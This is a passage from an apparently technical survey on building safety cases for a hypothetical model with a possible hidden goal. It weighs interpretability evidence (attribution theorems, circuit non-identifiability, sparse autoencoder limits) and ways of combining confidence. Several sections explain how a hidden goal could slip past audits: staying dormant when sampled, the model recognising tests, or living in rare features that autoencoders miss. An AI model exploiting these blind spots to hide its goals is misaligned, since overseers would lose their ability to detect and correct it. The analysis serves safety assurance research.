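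The argument about M fails this standard. A paper published next month could plausibly show that models like M can deceive people while every feature labelled "deception" stays inactive, and a responsible developer would change its decision after reading it. The standard also rules out steps in which the subclaims only make the conclusion likely. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a step that isn't deductive is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, so the developer has to state the missing subclaim and defend it.

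An argument can be indefeasible even if some doubts remain. A developer may leave a doubt unresolved if they can show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequences, falls below a threshold. Some doubts are minor individually but significant in large numbers. For example, 10 warnings left by an automated checker for people to review may be acceptable, but 100 may not be.

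Suppose M's autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activations in every transcript. The developer might call each gap minor, but the gaps recur throughout the audit and may all hide the same thing. A hidden goal could also have extremely bad consequences, so only a tiny chance of error would be acceptable. The developer would therefore find it hard to defend accepting the gaps as a residual doubt.

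### How much a clean audit should count

A reviewer's confidence in a claim after seeing the evidence, $P(C \mid E)$, is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because it may have been nearly as high beforehand. Confirmation measures try to isolate what the evidence contributed. Let $C$ be the useful claim that M has no hidden goal and $E$ the measured result of a clean audit. A measure due to the economist John Maynard Keynes compares confidence before and after:

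$$\text{Keynes}(C,E) = \log\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}$$

I. J. Good's measure comes from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\text{Good}(C,E) = \log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure in 1952 that uses the same two probabilities but always lies between −1 and 1:

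$$\text{KO}(C,E) = \frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \neg C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

This measure ranks evidence in the same order as Good's measure. A score of 0 means the evidence is irrelevant to the claim, and a score of 1 means the evidence could not have occurred if the claim were false.

In this example with invented figures, a reviewer is 90% confident that M has no hidden goal, and an audit of a model without one comes back clean 95% of the time. The rows differ only in how often the audit would come back clean if M did have a hidden goal. Logarithms are to base 10.

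| Chance of a clean audit despite a hidden goal | Likelihood ratio | Good | Kemeny-Oppenheim | Keynes | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 93.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 99.4% |

An audit that misses 60% of hidden goals leaves the reviewer 93.4% confident, but the reviewer was already 90% confident before it began. Final confidence can therefore make a weak audit look good. Keynes's measure has the opposite drawback of making the excellent audit look weak, because when confidence starts at 90%, the measure cannot exceed 0.046 however good the evidence is. Good's measure does not depend on the starting confidence, but it does depend on the audit's miss rate, which researchers can estimate only from models whose faults they already know.

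Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several measures, partly because each requires assessors to make a different judgement. To use Good's measure, assessors must judge how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, which people who are pleased with a clean result may not think to do. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 does not specify what score is high enough.

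Checking a measuring instrument can strengthen evidence more than taking further measurements with it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) models a test programme with made-up figures in which correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 3. The main problem is the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test has passed. If the engineers first confirm that the specification is easy to test against, the oracle becomes more reliable and incorrect software passes only 13.3% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5, although confidence in software that passes rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%. Feature labels play much the same role in M's audit as the oracle does here, so checking them might strengthen the case more than reading another thousand transcripts.

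### Why a second line of evidence may add little

Testing alone cannot support the strongest safety claims. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this directly would take around 115,000 years of testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if all we know about a system is that it has run for $n$ hours without a failure, it has only about an even chance of running another $n$ hours without one. But if engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, the same test makes it likely that the system will run another $10n$ hours without a critical failure. Knowledge of how a system works can therefore allow the same test results to support much stronger safety claims.

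*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies similar reasoning to neural networks. Burton wants developers to back up black-box tests with evidence about weaknesses inside the model, and lists analysis of a network's features as one possible source.

Safety engineers call an argument with separate lines of evidence multi-legged. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed such arguments in 2003. They wanted to know how much extra confidence a second leg provides, and the answer depends heavily on whether it can fail for the same reasons as the first. Bayes' rule shows why:

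$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises confidence. It is large only if that result was likely assuming the claim is true, but unlikely given the first result alone. After a thousand clean tests, another clean test is expected, so it raises confidence very little.

Take M again, with one leg of behavioural tests and one of explanations. Before seeing either, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that M has a hidden goal. Each method misses a hidden goal 20% of the time, and to keep the arithmetic simple, neither ever raises a false alarm. Clean tests alone reduce the doubt to

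$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.20} \approx 2.2\%$$

If the two methods fail independently, both miss a hidden goal $0.20 \times 0.20 = 4\%$ of the time, and two clean results reduce the doubt to about 0.4%.

Now suppose that half of each method's misses have a common cause, which is that M's goal stays dormant in every situation that either team samples. This happens in 10% of the cases where M has a hidden goal, and then both methods miss it. In the other 90%, each method misses it independently with probability 1/9, so each still has an overall miss rate of 20%. The chance that both miss it is

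$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 11.1\%$$

| Clean results from | Chance of missing a hidden goal | Likelihood ratio | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20% | 5 | 2.2% |
| Tests and explanations, independent | 4% | 25 | 0.4% |
| Tests and explanations, half of misses shared | 11.1% | 9 | 1.2% |

The explanations are equally accurate in the last two rows, but they leave a fifth of the earlier doubt when they fail independently of the tests and more than half of it when half of the misses are shared. Improving the explanations would not help much, since the doubt would only fall to 1.1% even if they caught every hidden goal that was active in the sample.

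Both legs can also fail together without a dormant goal. The same language model might label the features and grade the test transcripts, or the same team might apply one mistaken idea of what deception looks like. But if M behaves well because it recognises a test, the behavioural leg fails, while M's activations may show that it recognised the test. A developer should therefore check whether the legs are independent separately for each way the claim could be false.

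Bloomfield and Rushby offer a simpler calculation. If engineers are 95% confident in a claim from testing and 90% confident from an independent analysis of the code, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, for a confidence of 99.5%. They then multiply this by the engineers' confidence that the two lines of evidence are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The formula gives no credit for the case where the two are dependent, although the testing would still be worth something, so the result is better read as a cautious lower limit than as an estimate.

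A second leg can even justifiably reduce confidence. In an idealised model published in 2007, Littlewood and David Wright found that a diverse second leg could cut doubt to a third of its former level, but that wholly favourable evidence could sometimes weaken the original argument. This might happen, for example, when a result looks too good. If M's "deception" features stay inactive even when M is writing a story about a con artist, the auditors should question whether the features work.

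### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Those calculations covered one claim and at most two pieces of evidence. Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety case from confidence in its parts. In a 2017 study, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 such methods. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

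In one group of examples, a claim has 20 subclaims. Confidence is high in 19 of them and very low in the other, but the methods still give high confidence in the claim. With some methods, the result also depends on how the author divides the argument. The average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. In a third example, the argument depends on having a complete list of hazards. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

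Averaging the developer's confidence across the subclaims of M's argument can be misleading. If the developer is 95% confident in four of the five subclaims and 10% confident in coverage, the average is 78%. But the argument holds only if all five are true, and if they are independent, the chance of that is about 8%.

Graydon and Holloway also complained that inventors usually illustrate their methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical records. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Many practitioners have similar doubts. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view.

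Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the methods fail because they use probability where they should use logic. Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so an argument with one very weak subclaim never reaches the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the splitting example contrived, because someone who divides a test campaign into ten smaller ones should have less confidence in each.

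They have also abandoned their own earlier methods, one of which multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, while the other added up the doubts. With either method, deleting part of an argument could raise confidence in its conclusion. In a note added in August 2025, they withdrew both methods for general use. In the replacement, published that December, the formula depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion. The subclaims might cover different hazards, address the same worry in different ways, or describe steps that must all succeed in turn.

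Overall confidence in a claim depends heavily on the formula used to combine confidence in its subclaims. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence in three subclaims is 90%, 85% and 80%. Overall confidence is 55% if they add the doubts, 61% if they multiply the confidences, and 99.7% if the subclaims are independent answers to the same worry. A developer that wants a high figure therefore has an incentive to describe its evidence as diverse.

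The reply deals with most of the counterexamples, but not with the request for validation. It also moves the difficulty into the judgement of soundness, which is a yes-or-no decision by people. That judgement is the obstacle for M, because nobody can yet say that the subclaims about labels and coverage are true beyond credible doubt. A developer that followed Assurance 2.0 strictly would therefore never get to calculate a number.

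There is still a good argument for attempting some numbers. Words can hide disagreement, as when American officials before the Bay of Pigs invasion read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Numbers can also show when doubt about an argument matters more than the risk it claims to have established. If $p$ is the chance that the argument is right, the overall risk is

$$R = p\,R_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{wrong}}$$

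Suppose a safety case claims a yearly catastrophe risk of one in ten million, the target in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical case. Suppose also that reviewers are 99% confident in the argument, and that the risk would be one in ten thousand if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1.1 in a million, or 11 times the target, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

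### Assurance 2.0 on a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a frontier model is not capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk. They focused on a small part of it, the claim that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company shuts the model down within one more day. There is also a side-claim that no time passes between these steps.

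With illustrative probabilities, the researchers got an overall confidence of zero by adding the doubts and about 20% by multiplying the confidences. They then calculated that, for 95% confidence overall, each of the fragment's seven components that need a probability would have to reach about 99.3% ($0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$). They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for questions like whether executives would switch off a profitable model. The full safety case is much larger than this fragment.

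Bloomfield and Rushby later withdrew the methods that produced these results, but the new method does not improve the results. They reanalysed the fragment and found that multiplication is exactly right here, because each step depends on the one before it. The inputs of 48%, 81% and 56% still give about 22%.

To get reproducible probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to simulate a panel of 50 experts. On 100 resolved questions, the panel was better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus. It then judged seven defeaters in the cyber template to be 62% to 73% likely to hold. It gave only 19% to the defeater that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, the one closest to the worry about M. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but that doesn't show the answers are accurate. Fifty copies of one model probably share most of their blind spots,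 so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different backgrounds.

The researchers also ran into a problem with residual doubts. The template relies on monitoring after release because nobody can foresee every new kind of attack. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of the resulting risk, but that risk comes from the attacks nobody can foresee. A developer that accepts a residual doubt about unknown hidden goals would have the same difficulty estimating the risk.

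Barrett and colleagues' advice on finding defeaters is more practical than their numbers. The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) note in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose three rounds of challenge, by the team, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. The developer can then start with the defeaters that are most likely to hold, matter most and take the least effort to check.

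### Keeping a record of doubts

A search for defeaters is useful to later reviewers only if they can see what the searchers considered. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they raised or dismissed them. They drew up 16 criteria for good records from a survey of 46 papers and turned them into a standard card. The card records the doubt, who raised it and when, where in the system it applies, why it matters, and how the developer dealt with it.

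A card for M might describe the possibility that a familiar kind of deception has its own feature and so doesn't activate the general "deception" feature. It would list the reviewer who raised this doubt, the reviewer's expertise, and the versions of M and the autoencoder concerned. It would identify coverage as the subclaim at risk and record the experiments the auditors ran in response, along with any remaining doubt. It would also state when to revisit the doubt, for example after any further training of M. This last entry matters especially for explanations because further training can change M's internal features while the audit report stays the same.

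Cards would also make it harder to inflate a count of resolved defeaters, because each defeater needs a rationale and a severity. They do not help anyone think of new doubts or measure how much weight evidence should carry. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies of software-controlled physical systems, but have not yet tested whether reviewers who use them make better decisions.

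## Mathematical limits on what explanations can show

The weight a clean audit deserves depends on how often a model with a hidden goal would pass the same audit. Researchers have proved that two models can receive the same explanation even when they differ in the property an auditor is checking. They have also shown that one model can have many conflicting explanations that all pass the same tests. These results hold under stated conditions, and much of the disagreement is about whether real models meet those conditions.

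### When different models get the same scores

Take a model with one input, $x$, and suppose an auditor wants to know how its output would respond to a small change at $x=1$. The auditor uses an attribution method with a baseline of 0. With only one input, completeness forces the score to be $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever $f$ does elsewhere. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Output for $x$ from 0 to 0.8 | Output for $x$ above 0.8 | Effect of a small increase at $x=1$ | Score |
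|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | Output rises | 1 |
| B | $1.5x$ | $2-x$ | Output falls | 1 |
| C | $1.25x$ | $1$ | No change | 1 |
| D | $1-0.25x$ | $x$ | Output rises | 0 |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond in three different ways. Models A and D have different scores even though they are identical near $x=1$. Integrated gradients and SHAP give the same numbers here because completeness determines those numbers.

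Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version. A user has two hypotheses about how a model responds near some input, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them using only the attribution scores. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Taking the worst case over all the models in question, any complete and linear method gives

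$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing does as well as this; a coin flip, for example, gets 50% on both. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Extra inputs therefore don't help the user, because a counterexample need not depend on them.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the input must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the region of interest. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Linear models fail the second condition, and the scores give the right answer for them.

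For M, the theorem casts doubt on the influence subclaim that the attribution method detects a feature whenever it drives an action. If $x$ is the activity of a "deception" feature, then in model D the feature can score zero even though a small change in its activity would change the output.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the scores work for every model in a rich class, but M is a single model, and the scores may work better on it than on the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average cases too. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the local slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could show which way to move an input or whether the output depended on it. SHAP and integrated gradients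 were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These were small networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about a frontier model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising when a list of scores fails to describe a highly non-linear function. It proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but it also gives a more hopeful result for scores assigned to groups of inputs. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and free of ties all at once. Averaging scores over an ensemble of models restores stability but produces ties. This is little help to M's developer, who needs to know about M rather than the average of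 several similar models.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and knows that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. If the auditor tries $n$ random values in that range, the chance of catching such an effect is at least

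$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten inputs that may act together, about 20,000 runs give a chance of just over 90%, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

M's auditors can do the same with features by ablating or steering them. This could support the narrow claim that changing one feature would not have changed one action. It can't support the claim that no combination of feature changes would have changed the action, because a large dictionary has too many combinations to try. The calculation also needs a value for $L$, which somebody has to establish for M.

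Gradients can also answer some narrow questions, such as which inputs affect the output, which they show reliably for small enough changes. They are more limited as a basis for wider conclusions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because a function can have any slope at that point and do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

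Gradients become informative if the function is known to be smooth enough, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow. A developer can also show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, instead of at a single point. Each of these remedies would add a subclaim to M's safety case that needs its own evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting such assumptions alongside every heat map or ranking.

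### Many explanations of one network

A description of a model's internal mechanism could tell us more than a list of scores, but other descriptions may also fit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under the assumptions made, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense.

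Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its output perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Starting instead from just two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways of locating them in the network. Both algorithms had locations where they matched the network perfectly under intervention.

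Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained on images of digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training the smaller network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no significant further change beyond four functions. A frontier model performs many tasks at once, so its circuits might allow fewer competing explanations, but nobody has shown this.

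These findings weaken the labels subclaim for M. Even if auditors give a group of features a consistent, harmless interpretation, a less harmless one may fit equally well.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, if an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care whether another would do as well. This seems right for debugging, but in a safety case the rival explanations must also make the same predictions about untested situations. Two explanations of M could fit every audited transcript but lead to different predictions about what M would do with access to a company's servers.

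### How much freedom the translation has

Some researchers use a stricter test called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm and choose an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Then they run both the algorithm and the network on one input, replacing a variable's value in each with the value it has for another input. If the outputs keep matching, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

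Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the alignment map can be as complicated as researchers like. Some map will then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. Their theorem has four other conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
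- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

They argue that these are reasonable for language models, at least approximately. Because the activations identify the exact input, the map can act as a giant lookup table and implement the algorithm itself.

Sutter and colleagues also found this effect in experiments. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. A flexible map gave a 100% match between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The map did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. Testing a map on unfamiliar material is therefore a useful check, although the theorem doesn't establish how well a map will generalise.

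*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this theorem with older "triviality" arguments in philosophy, which suggest that almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation. It raises the question of whether to allow only a narrower class of translations, usually linear maps, which are too simple to act as lookup tables. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. But using them assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that models store some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe this assumption, so M's developer would have to justify it.

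Even then, a linear map can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the neuron's value is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and that a separate direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". If that direction's value is −0.5 for both subjects, the two states are $(-1,-0.5)$ and $(1,-0.5)$.

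An analyst picks the diagonal direction halfway between these two and gives the man's state the woman's value along that direction only. The result is $(0, 0.5)$, and the model writes "the man are". The intervention makes gender seem to control whether the verb is plural, although the gender neuron affects nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. A standard search method found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

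An auditor could make the same mistake with M by combining a direction that only detects talk of deception with another that changes M's actions. An intervention would then seem to confirm that the feature is labelled correctly and influences M, even though M doesn't use it. In the gender example, changing the two parts separately would reveal the problem.

### When sparse autoencoders find the right features

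Sparse autoencoders limit the possible readings by allowing only a few features to be active at once, but this doesn't always leave just one. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and at most two can be active. Then

$$(1.4,\,1.4) = 1.4\,(1,0)+1.4\,(0,1) = (0.8,0.6)+(0.6,0.8)$$

If the third direction is labelled "deception", one encoder will mark deception as active and another will not, although both use the same dictionary and reconstruct the activations equally well. The usual training penalty would favour the second encoder's reading because its activities sum to 2 instead of 2.8, but that is no evidence that M computes the activations that way.

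Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such dictionaries exist whenever two or more features can be active together. A "deception" feature in M's audit might therefore be inactive only because the encoder represented the same activations with other features.

They also proved a positive result. Two training runs will arrive at nearly the same features and activities, apart from their order and sign, if:

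- both autoencoders rebuild the activations accurately,
- features that occur together have clearly distinct directions,
- features occur in varied enough combinations, and
- their strengths vary enough within each combination.

When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with the software Lean, they found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it. Their improved autoencoders were almost perfectly consistent on artificial data but far from consistent on real models. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since two runs can agree and both be wrong about M. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to data unlike the training data, where a hidden goal might appear.

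Other guarantees need similar conditions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), full recovery of the true features depends on extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active at once. A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires few active features per example, nearly perpendicular feature directions and at least as many examples as features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They hypothesize that a model's representations are sums of a few directions, or features, from one fixed list. They prove that if these features also occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller list that describes the representations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. This gives a reason to hope that autoencoders will find the original list. In two large text embedding models,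 about 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features reappeared in every larger autoencoder. This supports the hypothesis, but Peng and colleagues have not yet tested it on a language model's residual stream.

Their guarantee covers only common features. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, a dictionary of size $m$ is sure to recover it when

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

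where $C$ is a constant and $T(m)$ adds up the shares for all the features beyond the $m$ most common. Suppose a million features don't fit in the dictionary, and each is active on one input in ten million. Then $T(m)$ is 0.1, and even if $C$ were only 1, the guarantee would cover just the features that are active on at least 10% of inputs. The bound is probably too pessimistic, since autoencoders recovered many more features in simulations.

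Still, a feature that M uses only for a rarely active goal is among the least likely to qualify, which is a problem for the coverage subclaim. The auditors could train the autoencoder on texts in which the feature is more common, but they would first have to guess what activates the goal.

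## Experiments testing whether explanations are faithful

Theorems about possible models don't settle how explanations perform on the networks people actually train. Researchers have tested this by scrambling networks, deleting the inputs that an explanation ranked highest, and building models whose correct explanation they knew in advance. They have found three kinds of failure. If an explanation is insensitive to the model, a different network would have given much the same result, which undermines the audit record as evidence about M. If the explanation omits part of the computation, M's deception may lie in the missing part, which undercuts the step from a clean record to an honest model. If the explanation's label is wrong, the error rebuts the subclaim that M's "deception" features represent deception.

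### Explanations that barely depend on the model

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image models by randomizing the weights, either cumulatively or one layer at a time, and comparing the heat maps before and after. Plain gradients pass this test on a linear model such as $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, because the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$ and changes with the weights.

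*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods failed, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Both alter the gradient calculation to get sharper pictures, but their maps did not depend on the network's weights or on the labels in its training data. The researchers checked the labels by training networks on shuffled ones. However convincing the picture, evidence that would look the same whatever the network had learned has a likelihood ratio of 1.

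Guided backpropagation may be more faithful than the earlier test suggested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a map of what the network uses and a map of the visible edges may highlight the same region. The follow-up therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer, and they looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. A developer would need to run the test on inputs like those its own model handles.

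Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, labelled them automatically, and scored each label by whether a language model could use it to tell if the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. Scores for the trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. A control in which each word received new random numbers every time it occurred scored close to chance.

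Text already contains many patterns that a random network may pass along, even though the network can't do anything useful with language. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" would be easy to label in a trained or a random network. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and found that features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. They therefore do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing about trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

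The failure here was in the score, and perhaps not in the features. But a developer that cited a high average label score to support the labels subclaim would be relying on evidence that a random network can also produce.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. In their strongest baseline, each feature's direction starts out random and has to stay close to its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On Gemma 2 2B, this baseline nearly matched fully trained SAEs:

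| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in from France to Japan, and check that the model still says Parisians speak French.

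These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because directions kept near their random starting points can still learn a lot. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$, which training can point anywhere in the remaining dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept detection still matched the fully trained SAE in one comparison, at 0.70, but with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

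The editing test therefore has some power to distinguish learned directions from random ones, while the detection test has little. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than of SAEs, and suggest requiring new SAEs to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

### Explanations that leave something out

A heat map is incomplete if the pixels it doesn't highlight contain what the network needed. The obvious test is to delete the highlighted pixels and see whether accuracy drops, but deletion also produces images unlike any the network has seen, which could lower accuracy by itself. To address this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from the images and trained a new network on what was left, repeating the training five times for each method and level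 of deletion.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran the test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. A new network trained on the remaining 30%, which these methods had ranked lowest, did just as well as one trained on the full images. This gives reason to doubt that an input with a low attribution score is unimportant.

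This result is less damaging than it sounds. Neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, so, as Hooker and colleagues point out, accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. The retrained network is also a different network, which may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. In addition, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. This bias may have affected the CIFAR-10 experiment. The methods with smooth maps scored best, and smoothing another method's maps raised its score to their level, although blurring a map adds no information about the network.

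Korznikov and colleagues directly measured what SAEs omit by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, so rarity caused much of its difficulty.

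The result agrees with Peng and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only common features, and it supplies a serious undercutting defeater for M's coverage subclaim.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on its random initialization. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in that initialization, matched the features across each pair, and counted a match as shared if the two features' directions were similar enough. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in the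 other SAE responded to something unrelated.

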